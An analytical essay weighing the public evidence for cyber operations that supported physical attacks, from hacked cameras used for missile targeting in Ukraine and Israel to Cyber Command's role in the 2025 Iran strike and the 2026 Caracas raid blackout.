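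Such pictures could help Russia locate a missile battery or see which of its own missiles got through. The SSU said Russia had used the cameras to prepare and adjust strikes, but it did not identify a strike that had changed as a result. Russia would almost certainly have launched the attack without them. The SSU also said it had blocked about 10,000 cameras since the invasion began, but that figure covers cameras Russia could have used, and many may never have been hacked.

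Russian hackers also looked for weapons being shipped to the front. In May 2025 agencies from eleven countries reported that Fancy Bear had probably used cameras near border crossings, military bases and railway stations to track aid entering Ukraine (CISA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*). In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% of the group's attempts to gain access were in Ukraine, 9.9% in Romania and 4% in Poland.

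The group also broke into transport companies and sought accounts with details of aid shipments, such as train numbers, routes and cargo. A shipping document can show that a train carries ammunition, and a camera can show that the train has just crossed the border. With both, Russia could try to hit the cargo inside Ukraine without attacking a NATO country. The agencies did not report any case of this.

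### Watching where missiles land

Iran has used Israeli cameras for battle damage assessment. In June 2025, after missiles hit high-rise buildings in Tel Aviv, a former Israeli cybersecurity official warned on the radio that Iranians had been trying to connect to cameras to learn where their missiles had landed, according to Bloomberg's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025). Israel censors some information about where missiles land, which makes a live view more valuable.

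An army can save many missiles by checking what each one hit. If each missile has a 30% chance of destroying its target, an army that can't see the results must fire seven to be more than 90% sure of destroying it. If it can check after each shot and stop once the target is destroyed, it needs about three on average for the same chance of success.

Amazon's researchers found that MuddyWater, a hacking group that the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry, set up a server in May 2025 and used it on 17 June to reach a hacked machine with live camera feeds from Jerusalem. Iran fired missiles at the city on 23 June. The researchers consider the timing more than a coincidence, but Iran had been firing missiles at Israel since 13 June, so almost any intrusion that week would have come shortly before an attack. Israeli officials' statement that Iran was using cameras to adjust its aim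 is better evidence that the feeds served the missile campaign.

Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said that Iran took control of a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science just before hitting the building with a ballistic missile, according to Security Management's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says*. The camera could have shown Iran whether the missile had hit, though Iran did not need it to find a well-known research institute.

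Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, believes cameras also let planners adjust their aim while they have "weapons in flight" (CyberScoop's *Amazon warns of global rise in specialized cyber-enabled kinetic targeting*). This is plausible for a drone with a live radio link. Crews normally set a ballistic missile's target before launch, so a camera would usually only help them aim the next missile.

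When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iranian hackers began searching for cameras across a much wider area. *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026), by Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, recorded a sharp rise in such attempts in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Lebanon and Cyprus. Iran also fired missiles at most of these countries.

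Check Point suggests that defenders could treat such attempts as an early warning of missile attacks, but the attempts from earlier in 2026 give little support for this. The company saw waves of them in Israel on 14–15 January, on 24 January and in early February. The war did not begin until 28 February, and Iran did not start it. The hackers may have been preparing to respond to an attack that Iran feared.

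### Does a search lead to a strike?

Amazon's other case shows how hard it is to infer that hacking led to an attack. Imperial Kitten, a group that probably works for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, broke into a ship's AIS platform in December 2021 and into cameras aboard a ship in August 2022. On 27 January 2024 it searched for the location of a particular ship. On 1 February the US military reported that the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had unsuccessfully attacked that ship with a missile. Amazon calls the connection "unmistakable".

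The position from 27 January could not have guided the missile. A ship at 12 knots covers 1,440 nautical miles in five days, so the Houthis would have needed much newer information. The search might have helped someone choose the ship or start following it, but the Houthis could also have found it from its public AIS broadcasts.

The match could also be a coincidence. If each ship has a probability p of coming under attack within five days, the probability that at least one of n lookups precedes an attack by chance is

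1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that a single lookup matches an attack, is 0.2%. The match in Amazon's case would be impressive if the hackers had looked up only one ship. But if they looked up 100, the chance of at least one match is 18%. Amazon has not published the number of lookups.

The true risk may also have been higher for the ships that interested the group. The hackers and the Houthis both had reasons to pick ships linked to Israel or the United States, even without any contact between them. If such ships had a 1% chance of being attacked in any five-day period, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 lookups was followed by an attack within five days. If Amazon published all the lookups, researchers could test this by comparing the attack rate for those ships with the rate for similar ships the group ignored.

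### Tehran's traffic cameras

*Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times, draws on accounts from people who knew about the operation to kill Khamenei. It reports that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and received their pictures for years. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked near Khamenei's compound. Software added each guard's address, working hours, route to work and usual assignment to a file. This gave Israel a pattern of life for the guards, and so for the people they protected.

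Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* quotes the security researcher Matt Brown, who suspects that the cameras were on a private network. Getting into such a network is difficult, but the cameras inside often have no passwords, so getting in was probably the hardest step. A 2026 scan found nearly 2,000 unprotected cameras in all of Iran, while Tehran alone has tens of thousands of cameras, so openly accessible cameras probably do not explain Israel's access.

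Iran's leaders had been warned that Tehran's cameras were insecure. Hackers had repeatedly broken into them since 2021, and in September 2025 a senior member of parliament said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections. But the government had installed many of the cameras to help suppress protests, so switching them off would have weakened its control of the streets.

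On the morning of the strike, information from the cameras and hacked mobile networks indicated that the meeting with Khamenei was on schedule and senior officials were on their way. Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm that a target of this importance is present. The CIA also had a human source, whose information the Financial Times describes as more concrete.

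That source may have mattered more than the cameras. The United States and Israel had planned to start the war on Friday night but waited until Saturday morning because the CIA learned that Khamenei would be at the compound then, according to a New York Times report cited in The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*. The cameras probably contributed more to the years-long effort to learn who guarded whom, and to the final check. Without them, Israel might still have bombed the compound on the CIA's information, but with a greater risk of missing Khamenei.

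Two anonymous people also confirmed to the Associated Press that the cameras had played a part. They may be the same people who spoke to the Financial Times, so the two reports may not be independent. The operation also depended on Khamenei staying above ground. One of the Financial Times' sources said Khamenei had two bunkers where Israel's bombs could not have reached him.

### Searching the footage

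Access to thousands of cameras used to have limited value because people had to watch the footage. If an intruder had 5,000 feeds and each analyst could watch four at a time, watching them all around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 3,750 analysts a day.

Image-recognition software replaces most of this work by turning video into a searchable list. It detects the people and vehicles in each frame and records features such as a number plate, the colour of a car or the proportions of a face, along with the time and place. For example, an analyst can search for a white van near a certain gate on Saturday mornings and watch only the clips that match. Experts told the Associated Press that AI can now do in real time what once took teams of analysts weeks or months.

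Some cameras do part of the analysis themselves. Scientific American describes camera models that send a digital description of each face along with the video, so a computer can identify people even in grainy pictures. If the police use such a system to find women without headscarves, an intruder may be able to use the same descriptions to find officials.

The software still makes mistakes, and a larger share of its matches are wrong when the target rarely appears on camera. Suppose it compares a million faces with one wanted man's each day and wrongly matches one in 100,000, producing ten false matches. If it also correctly matches the man once, ten of its eleven matches will be wrong. Someone therefore has to check the matches before a strike. Amit Assa, a former official of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the Associated Press that seeing a person's face on a screen helps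 commanders decide whether to attack.

The published accounts do not explain which of these methods Israel used in Tehran. The Financial Times mentions "complex algorithms" and reports that Israel had in recent years automated much of the work of tracking individuals.

### After the first bombs

A pattern of life is useful only while people keep their habits. Once bombs start falling, officials may stop going to their offices, give up their phones or move into bunkers. The New York Times reported that in the 2025 war, Israeli planners wanted to find 20 to 25 people and hit them all in the opening strike, because they assumed that any survivors would be more careful. In 2026 they again judged that Iran's leaders would be much harder to find once the war had begun.

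The defender may also cut the connection, as Iran did when it shut down the country's internet about four hours into the 2026 attack. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, doubts that hacking was the only reason, because the government also shuts down the internet when it fears protests. But he suggests that wartime hacking may be self-limiting, since the more it achieves, the more reason the victim has to disconnect. He concludes that Israel and the United States benefited from their dominance in cyberspace for only a few hours.

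That is probably too short. Israel found the bunker meeting on the fourth day of the 2025 war, after Iran had already tightened its rules on phones. Scores of senior Iranian officials also died in the weeks after Khamenei's death, according to Scientific American, although its evidence that cameras helped concerns only the first attack. Using cameras to see where missiles land does not depend on anyone's routine, so they remain useful while missile attacks continue and the feeds stay connected.

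## June 2025: cyber operations in the Israel–Iran war

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the two countries fought for twelve days before a ceasefire. The best-known hacks of the war wiped a bank's data and took about $90 million from a cryptocurrency exchange, but they had little to do with the fighting. The clearest case of a cyber operation supporting an attack came when the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, though officials did not describe the operation until early 2026.

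The table uses Iranian time. The dates for internet disruptions come from *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), a study by the rights organisation Miaan Group and internet-monitoring groups.

| Date | The war | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Israel attacks air defences, commanders and nuclear sites | Iran announces temporary internet restrictions |
| 16 June | Israel bombs a bunker where Iran's security council is meeting | |
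| 17 June | Air strikes continue | Hackers wipe Bank Sepah's data; Iran bans officials from using connected devices |
| 18 June | Air strikes continue | Hackers take about $90 million from the Nobitex exchange; a near-total internet shutdown begins |
| 20–21 June | Israel bombs air defences to prepare for the US strike | Bank Sepah's cards work again; internet traffic begins to recover |
| 22 June | The United States bombs Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan | Cyber Command disrupts a connected military system |
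| 24 June | Ceasefire | |
| 25 June | | Internet traffic returns to expected levels |

### Israel's opening attack

Just after midnight on 13 June, small explosive drones hit Iranian radars and communications sites. Israeli commandos had reportedly hidden the drones in Iran months earlier, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. More than 200 fighter aircraft attacked minutes later. Israeli intelligence had mapped Iran's air defences, and the air force hit most of them in the first strike, according to Axios' *How Israeli spies and pilots crippled an Iranian counterstrike* (2025). The attack also killed the heads of Iran's air defence and drone forces. An Israeli official told Axios that Iran could not respond immediately because nobody was left to give the order.

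Withington lists cyber operations and electronic warfare among the methods Israel used against Iran's air defences, but drones, commandos and bombs did the damage that CSIS and Axios describe. ProPublica reports that Israel sent a fake message summoning senior Iranian commanders to a meeting in a bunker, then bombed it. The message would clearly have enabled the strike, because it gathered people whom Israel would otherwise have had to find separately. Sending it may have required access to an Iranian network, or only a convincing imitation of someone the commanders trusted.

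After a few days, Israel claimed "full aerial superiority" over Iran, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025), an American think tank. The institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that Israeli jets had by then spent about two and a half hours over Tehran on a single mission, and that Israel lost no crewed aircraft in the campaign.

### The American strike and the network node

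In the American raid, Operation Midnight Hammer, seven B-2 stealth bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, starting at Fordo at about 2:10 a.m. on 22 June, while a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Other bombers had flown west over the Pacific as decoys, and fighters flew ahead of the B-2s to look for enemy aircraft and missile batteries. General Caine said that Iran's fighters "did not fly" and that its missile systems apparently "did not see us" (Olay, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*).

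At that briefing, Caine listed Cyber Command among the organisations that had supported the strike but did not explain what it had done. A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that it had most likely provided a kind of "cyber escort package", keeping intruders out of the networks that the American aircraft relied on and making sure those networks kept running.

In early February 2026, several anonymous officials told The Record that Cyber Command had also attacked, disrupting a military system that was connected to the three nuclear sites but separate from them. They said this helped stop Iran from launching missiles at the American aircraft. Using intelligence from the National Security Agency, the hackers hit an "aim point", a node they had already mapped on a computer network, such as a router or server. This was easier than breaking into a military system inside one of the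 fortified sites.

Since each step in air defence depends on the one before, the failure of one component can disable the whole system. If a router stops passing radar reports to the missile batteries, their crews no longer know where to look. The defender has to protect every component, because the attacker can choose whichever is easiest to reach.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system needs ten components, and hackers have a 20% chance of getting into any one of them in time. If they must break into a particular component, they succeed 20% of the time. If any of the ten will do, and the chances are independent, they succeed with probability

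1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If every component has a backup that the hackers must also disable, again with a 20% chance of success, the probability of breaking the chain falls to 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. As Mattes pointed out, newer air defences have several ways to communicate, so the American hackers either found a node with no good backup or needed to disrupt the system only briefly. A brief disruption might have been enough, since the Americans hit all three sites in less than half an hour.

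The officials would not identify the device, and The Record withheld some details at its sources' request. It did not report how the hackers reached the node, how long the disruption lasted or how many missile batteries it affected. Caine said the operation went from planning to execution in "a matter of weeks", so the United States may have mapped the network long before. It had prepared to disable Iran's air defences a decade earlier under Nitro Zeus, but The Record does not connect the two operations.

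### What the hack added

Iran's air defences were already badly damaged when the B-2s arrived. Israel had bombed them in October 2024, and its army radio said those strikes had destroyed all of Iran's "strategic defence capabilities", according to Firstpost. This was exaggerated, since Israel found many more air defences to bomb the following June. American planners still saw threats after a week of that war. According to Axios' *At Trump's request, Israel cleared way for U.S. bombers in Iran* (2025), Trump asked Israel to destroy as many air defences as possible in southern Iran, and the United States supplied a list of targets. Iran International's *Israel cleared path for US bombers ahead of Iran strike* (2025) reports that Israel destroyed several in the 48 hours before the raid.

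Israel's flights are the best available guide to what would have happened without the hack. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted on the first day that the strikes on air defences would make it easier for Israel to use its older, non-stealthy aircraft over Iran. If Israeli aircraft could fly over Tehran for days without losing a pilot, seven stealth bombers with a fighter escort would probably have survived one night. The comparison is imperfect because Israel may also have used hacking and jamming to protect its aircraft, and the defences around Fordo may have been stronger than elsewhere.

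Caine's remark that the missile systems "did not see us" fits three explanations. Stealth and decoys may have hidden the bombers, in which case the batteries would have had nothing to shoot at even with a working network. The hack may instead have cut off the batteries' radar reports. Space Force jamming units also supported the raid, so jamming is a third possibility.

A single successful raid cannot show whether the hack reduced the risk. Suppose planners thought there was a 4% chance of losing a bomber without the hack and a 2% chance with it. Halving the risk to the crews would be a good reason to use it. But all the bombers would return 96% of the time without the hack and 98% of the time with it, so their safe return is almost no evidence that it worked.

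The hack was probably extra protection for a raid that would have succeeded without it. The United States could have lost its access to the network by using it, so planners presumably thought the remaining danger was serious or expected to lose the access soon.

### Bank Sepah and Nobitex

The hacking group Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility for the attacks on Bank Sepah and Nobitex, and accused both of helping Iran evade sanctions. The group had previously attacked Iran's fuel system. An analyst at Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told Fortune (2025) that the group had repeatedly been linked to Israeli operatives.

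On 17 June the group said it had destroyed all of Bank Sepah's data. Iran's Fars news agency said the disruption should end within hours, according to This is Beirut's *Cyberattack Hits State-Owned Bank in Iran*. But Hamidreza Amouzegar, an engineer at the banking software company Dotin, described much worse damage in Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025). He said the bank's main data centre had gone offline, and when staff tried the backup site they found the same damage there. Pasargad, another large bank, also lost data, but nobody claimed that attack.

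Amouzegar's team restored basic card services at Sepah by 20 June, using partial offline backups. He said the bank recovered fully on 27 June. Until then, a data centre that Dotin had built inside a suitcase handled more than 60 million transactions, about two days' normal business for Sepah. But Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target major banks* (2025) reported on 29 June that internet banking and cash machines were still mostly down. Amouzegar may have meant only the bank's central systems, and his company had an interest in describing a quick recovery.

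On 18 June, hackers took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and almost certainly destroyed it by sending it to addresses that contained political messages. Spending cryptocurrency requires the secret key for its address. People can get a chosen word into an address by generating random keys until one produces it, but this works only for short words. Bitcoin addresses use 58 different characters, so matching a particular sequence of 20 would take about 58²⁰ attempts, or 2 × 10³⁵, which is nearly six billion years' work for a computer making a billion billion attempts a second. A valid address containing a long message can be written without generating a key, but then nobody can spend the money sent to it. Elliptic therefore concluded that the hackers had "burned" the money to send a political message, as cryptonewz (2025) reported.

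The hackers also exposed Nobitex's source code, according to SecurityWeek. The exchange began to reopen on 29 June, but only for verified users, who still could not deposit, withdraw or trade, according to The Block's *Iranian crypto exchange Nobitex begins restoring service following $90 million exploit* (2025).

There is little sign that either attack helped a military operation. Bank Sepah pays Iran's armed forces, so a long outage might have hurt morale, but its cards were working again within about three days. Israeli aircraft were already flying freely over Iran before the attack on the bank began. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* (2025), by the American air force officer Derek Ray, suggests that Israel delayed its major cyberattacks to keep the air strikes secret. That would explain the timing of the attacks on Sepah and Nobitex, but it would mean that they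 did not prepare the way for the air strikes. In Kostyuk and Gartzke's terms, they look independent of the physical attack.

### Iran disconnects itself

The attacks on Sepah and Nobitex gave Iran's government a reason to cut the country off from the global internet. When the shutdown began on 18 June, a government spokesperson cited attacks on banks, the hack of the cryptocurrency exchange and the enemy's use of drones controlled over the internet.

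In the 2025 shutdown, the Iranian government filtered internet traffic at the border but left in place the routes that tell the rest of the internet how to reach the country. It falsified the directory that converts website names into addresses, allowed only a few types of traffic, and inspected encrypted connections to cut those to forbidden sites. International traffic fell by about 90%, while Iran's domestic network kept running. In a 2019 shutdown, Iranian providers had withdrawn the routes, which took more than a day and was easy to detect from abroad.

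Blocking foreign traffic can stop hackers abroad from entering a system or controlling software they have already planted there, and it could have cut off hacked cameras. But the block came too late to protect Sepah and Nobitex. Iran's deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, publicly questioned the argument about drones because a drone Iran had shot down used its own satellite link. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group told the Deccan Herald that the restrictions would do little against Israeli intelligence because its operatives were already inside Iran.

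The internet shutdown probably hurt Iranian civilians more than it hurt Israel. Miaan Group found that people got lost while fleeing cities because they could not use Google Maps. The government also blocked the text-message codes that people needed to sign in to secure messaging apps. *Digital frontlines* (Khorrami, 2025), a Middle East Institute analysis, found that the shutdown paralysed commerce and interfered with warnings about Israeli strikes. Miaan considers cybersecurity mainly a pretext for controlling information, and Iran's history of shutdowns during protests supports that view.

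The shutdown also did not prevent the American cyber operation. The B-2s began bombing about 21 hours after internet traffic started to recover, while traffic was still far below normal. Cyber Command may have reached the military system without using the public internet, or through a connection that stayed open. Uren's idea that victims can limit wartime hacking by disconnecting may therefore apply better to civilian targets than to military networks.

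On 17 June, as its second defensive measure, Iran banned officials and their security teams from using devices connected to public networks, according to Iran International's *Iran bans use of internet-connected devices by officials and security staff* (2025). AP (2025) reported that the ban covered phones, smart watches and laptops. The ban came a day after Israel bombed the security council's bunker, which Iranian officials believed Israel had found through bodyguards' phones. Giving up these devices would make officials harder to track, but also harder to reach in an emergency. Israel could thus slow Iran's command without attacking its networks, by making officials afraid to use them.

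### Iran's attacks on Israel

Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said that Iran ran 1,200 social-engineering campaigns during the war, each aimed at thousands of Israelis. Such campaigns trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files, often through phishing emails. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that Iran had tried to target every citizen multiple times. Israel has about ten million people, so reaching each of them even twice would have required an average of nearly 17,000 targets per campaign.

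Other measures of the increase vary widely. The Jerusalem Post reports that calls and other reports to the directorate's emergency centre rose 75% above the monthly average during the war, while Khorrami says attacks rose by more than 700%. Both could be true if security software blocked most of the extra attacks before anyone noticed them. L'Orient Today's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026) reports that Karadi counted about 1,600 hostile incidents in June 2025, compared with 4,800 in June 2026.

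The damage seems to have been small. Israel's state comptroller, who audits the government, found that no cyber incident had significantly harmed the economy between October 2023 and the end of his audit in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. The directorate recorded an attack in 2025 that wiped customers' servers at a cloud company, but the newspaper's summary of the directorate's annual report does not date the attack to the war.

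Some Iranian hacking accompanied physical attacks. Iran used cameras to observe missile strikes, sent threatening emails to staff at the Weizmann Institute before a missile hit it, and published leaked data to increase fear. The emails could increase the missile's psychological effect but not its accuracy, and staff who took them seriously might have left the building.

### Before and after the disclosure

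The Atlantic Council's *What the Israel-Iran conflict revealed about wartime cyber operations* (2025) concluded that cyber operations had given neither side a decisive advantage and were useful mainly for gathering intelligence and shaping information. Ray went further at the end of December, writing that cyberattacks would not "knock down the door" for physical attacks.

About five weeks later, The Record described an operation that had helped do something very similar. Ray may still be right about the war as a whole, because Israel's bombs had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence. The Atlantic Council's description of cyber as an "incremental, enabling capability" fits the American operation well, though it was written without access to the details.

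The disclosure shows that an enabling operation may have taken place even when there is no public evidence of it. Officials kept this one secret for more than seven months, even though Caine had named Cyber Command the morning after the raid and reporters had immediately asked what it did.

The officials' account still needs independent confirmation. They spoke anonymously a month after the raid in Venezuela, when the US government was becoming more willing to publicise its hacking, and they described their own side's success. Iran could test the account by checking what its missile crews received that night, but it would have little reason to publish what it found.

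## 2026: the Caracas raid and the war on Iran

On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Eight weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Officials had waited more than seven months after the 2025 strike on Iran to describe the hacking that supported it. In 2026 President Trump and General Caine hinted at hacking on the day of the Caracas raid, and Caine credited Cyber Command again within three days of the first bombs on Iran. They gave few details. People in Caracas soon photographed bullet holes in the city's electricity substations, which casts doubt on the suggestion that hackers caused the blackout.

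### The raid on Caracas

In Operation Absolute Resolve, helicopters carrying special forces and FBI agents crossed the Caribbean at about 100 feet, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026). The wider force of about 150 aircraft came from 20 bases on land and sea. DefenseScoop quotes Caine as saying that when the helicopters neared the coast, Cyber Command, Space Command and others "began layering different effects" to "create a pathway" for them. According to Fox News, he also said that aircraft used weapons to disable air defences near the capital.

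Helicopters need this kind of help more than jets because they are slower. Over the sea, a radar antenna 10 metres high can detect a helicopter flying at 30 metres from about 36 kilometres away. At 250 kilometres an hour, the helicopter takes nearly nine minutes to cover that distance, more than twice as long as a fast jet takes to cross the 54 kilometres in the 2007 example.

In mid-January, unnamed officials told the New York Times that Cyber Command had cut the power and interfered with air defence radars. A second Times report on 27 January also credited it with disrupting radios, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*. Matishak specifies handheld radios.

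A simple handheld radio transmits directly to others nearby, so a remote hacker has nothing to break into. But many police and military radios depend on a central computer that assigns a channel to each conversation, and disabling that computer can silence all of them at once. Jamming would work on either kind, and the published accounts do not describe which kind the Venezuelan forces used.

American jammers were certainly present. The Modern War Institute at West Point singles out the Navy's EA-18G Growler jamming aircraft for their role in disabling the air defences. In October the Wall Street Journal reported that Space Force electronic warfare systems had created a "protective bubble" for the raid, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Fuerza Espacial de EE.UU revela las armas utilizadas en Venezuela* (2026). Trump credited a secret weapon he called "The Discombobulator". Hackers may have disrupted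 a radar or a radio network, but it is impossible to tell from the public accounts which effects were theirs and which came from the jammers and bombs.

Venezuela's defences may not have needed much disrupting. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that the condition of the country's Russian and Chinese equipment was unclear. If crews had not maintained it, some of the radars the Americans reportedly blinded may already have been out of order.

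### Who turned off the lights?

The power cut is easier to investigate because residents could see it. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* presents the case for hacking. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, noted that in videos the lights went out immediately, without the flickering of an ordinary rolling blackout. Another expert said that only areas where the operation took place lost power. Several substations were working again within two hours, and Barlet argued that bombed substations would not have recovered so quickly.

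These signs make an ordinary breakdown unlikely, but they do not rule out a physical attack. When equipment short-circuits, circuit breakers disconnect it within a fraction of a second, so a substation hit by gunfire also loses power at once. Gunfire is at least as selective as hacking, and engineers can often restore power to a district by supplying it through a different line.

Something like that seems to have happened in Caracas. The state power company, Corpoelec, said the attack severely damaged two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar (statement reproduced in Airwars, 2026). The energy ministry said Panamericana supplied the Nueva Granada and Caricuao circuits, among others. By the next day Corpoelec had restored those two circuits, although Panamericana's equipment and control room were wrecked.

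CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of the damage, which began to appear on 5 January and showed bullet marks, blown doors, destroyed equipment and leaking oil. Videos of a third damaged substation, at the Fuerte Tiuna military complex, appeared on 12 January and showed some fires still burning. Venezuela's government blamed missiles. Earl Shockley, a former grid operations engineer, saw what he took to be .50-calibre bullet holes, and other experts thought helicopters and planes had probably done the damage. Grid operators, cybersecurity specialists and military experts told CyberScoop that the visible damage was enough to cause the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid security consultancy, asked why anyone who planned to shoot up the substations would also need to hack them.

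Hacking and shooting may do different jobs. An intruder can open breakers across a wide area at a chosen moment, but operators may close them again within minutes. Shockley suggested that the Americans might have switched off the power first and then damaged equipment to slow the grid's recovery. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said a cyberattack beforehand could help more missiles get through. Hackers could also have helped without touching a breaker, by spying on the grid for months to show planners which substations to hit.

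SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* mentions another possible cause of the blackout, a graphite bomb, which military experts had suggested in the first days. Such a bomb short-circuits electrical equipment, usually by scattering fine conducting fibres over it, and would cause a sudden, local power cut with less damage than an explosive.

### Minutes, hours or days

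Accounts of the blackout's length differ partly because they describe different places. *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) relays the Times report that most Caracas residents lost power for only a few minutes, while some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was seized lost it for much longer. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated* covers the same report.

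| Account | Area | Duration | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, in all three summaries | Most of Caracas | A few minutes | Unnamed US officials |
| The same report, in SecurityWeek | Near the base | Up to 36 hours | New York Times |
| The same report, in Goodin and SC Media | Near the base | Three days | New York Times |
| Axios | Several substations | Less than two hours | Not stated |
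| Valentina Aguana, in CyberScoop | A very few areas | A few minutes | Her team in Venezuela |
| Aguana | Other affected areas | A couple of hours | Her team in Venezuela |
| Corpoelec | More than 40 districts and neighbourhoods | Still dark on 4 January | Company statement |

The figures of 36 hours and three days both come from the Times, so they are not separate estimates. SC Media cites SecurityWeek, whose article now gives 36 hours, so the Times may have corrected its figure after the first summaries appeared. Corpoelec's statement fits either number. The raid was in the early hours of 3 January, so places without power on 4 January had been without electricity for at least most of a day, much longer than the couple of hours that Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer now living in Spain, reported.

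How much of the city lost power is better evidence of the cause than how long the worst-hit areas stayed dark. The three damaged substations supplied particular districts in the south, so the damage explains nearly all of the outage if only those districts lost power. If most of Caracas really lost power for a few minutes, a hacker opening breakers would be a good explanation and damage to three local substations a poor one.

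Most of the public evidence points to a local outage. Reuters witnesses that night placed it in the south of the city, near a major military base, according to Atlas News' *S004-VENEZUELA PREOCUPACION POBLACION EXPLOSIONES* (2026). Aguana said a widespread blackout "was never a thing" for her team, and Miller had seen no proof of one despite his many contacts in the region's power industry. However, Trump's remark that the lights of Caracas were "largely turned off" and the accounts of officials who spoke to the Times suggest a wider outage. The security company Truesec notes that the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a loss of internet connectivity in Caracas during the power cuts, but a local outage could also have caused that.

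Three kinds of record could settle the question:

- Breaker logs. Protective equipment often records why a breaker opened and when. A breaker that opened on command, before any short circuit, would suggest hacking. But an insider could also have switched it by hand, a possibility that the former White House cyber official J. Michael Daniel raised with Axios.
- Copies of the control computers. These might contain malicious software or show commands that no operator sent. Mandiant used evidence of this sort to reconstruct Russia's October 2022 power cut in Ukraine.
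- Minute-by-minute internet data for each district. Most home routers stop when the power does, so a citywide cut would show up as a short, deep drop in districts far from the damaged substations.

Outsiders might have access only to the last of these. An analyst at the industrial security company Dragos told Axios that Corpoelec might not have the data needed to identify sabotage, and that Cyber Command has no incentive to give details. CyberScoop found in early 2026 that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed a cyberattack on the grid. General Joshua Rudd, who took over Cyber Command in 2026, later wrote in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that his staff had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" into the mission, but his account does not mention electricity.

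The doubts have faded with repetition, as they did after the 2007 raid on Syria. SC Media called the cyber strikes "substantiated" in a headline, based on the anonymous officials' accounts, and by March Uren was stating as fact that hackers had caused the blackout.

### What hacking added in Caracas

The helicopters would probably have got through without a blackout. RUSI argues that the mission depended on disabling the air defences, which the Americans could do with jamming or bombs even with the grid running. Military radars usually have their own generators. The Times reported that the loss of power and radar let the helicopters enter Venezuela undetected, but explosions were waking people across Caracas as the helicopters arrived. Darkness may still have helped soldiers with night-vision equipment and made it harder for the defenders to organise.

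Intelligence may have been the larger contribution of cyber operations to the raid. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency's cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" behind it. *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) quotes him as saying that without that picture, special forces could not have located Maduro and seized him within four minutes of landing. Few officials have said so directly what would have happened without hacking.

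Ellis gave no details that would let anyone check his claim. Otto (2026), in *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, reports that Ellis, speaking at a cybersecurity conference, cited the raid as evidence of how central cyber teams had become. Axios reported that the CIA had been laying the groundwork inside Venezuela for months, so human sources may have provided much of the same information. Still, locating the target matters more to a raid to capture one man than cutting the power, because the raid can succeed without a blackout but fails if he is in another building.

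Earlier American hacking in Venezuela offers a rough comparison, although it was not designed to support a raid. During Trump's first term, the CIA disabled the computer network of Maduro's intelligence service, and Cyber Command interrupted the satellite communications of Russian mercenaries sent to protect him. *The Cyber Regime Change Pipe Dream* (Uren, 2025) reports that both operations worked technically, but Maduro stayed in power. A later edition of the same newsletter, on Lawfare, attributes such failures partly to the lack of accompanying real-world action. These operations show that the United States could get into important Venezuelan networks for years without getting any closer to removing Maduro.

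### The first movers in Iran

Trump's final order for the attack on Iran reached Central Command at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February. The main strikes began about nine and a half hours later, at 9:45 a.m. in Tehran. In a briefing on 2 March, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers" and said they disrupted Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. More than 100 aircraft followed in a single wave, and American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

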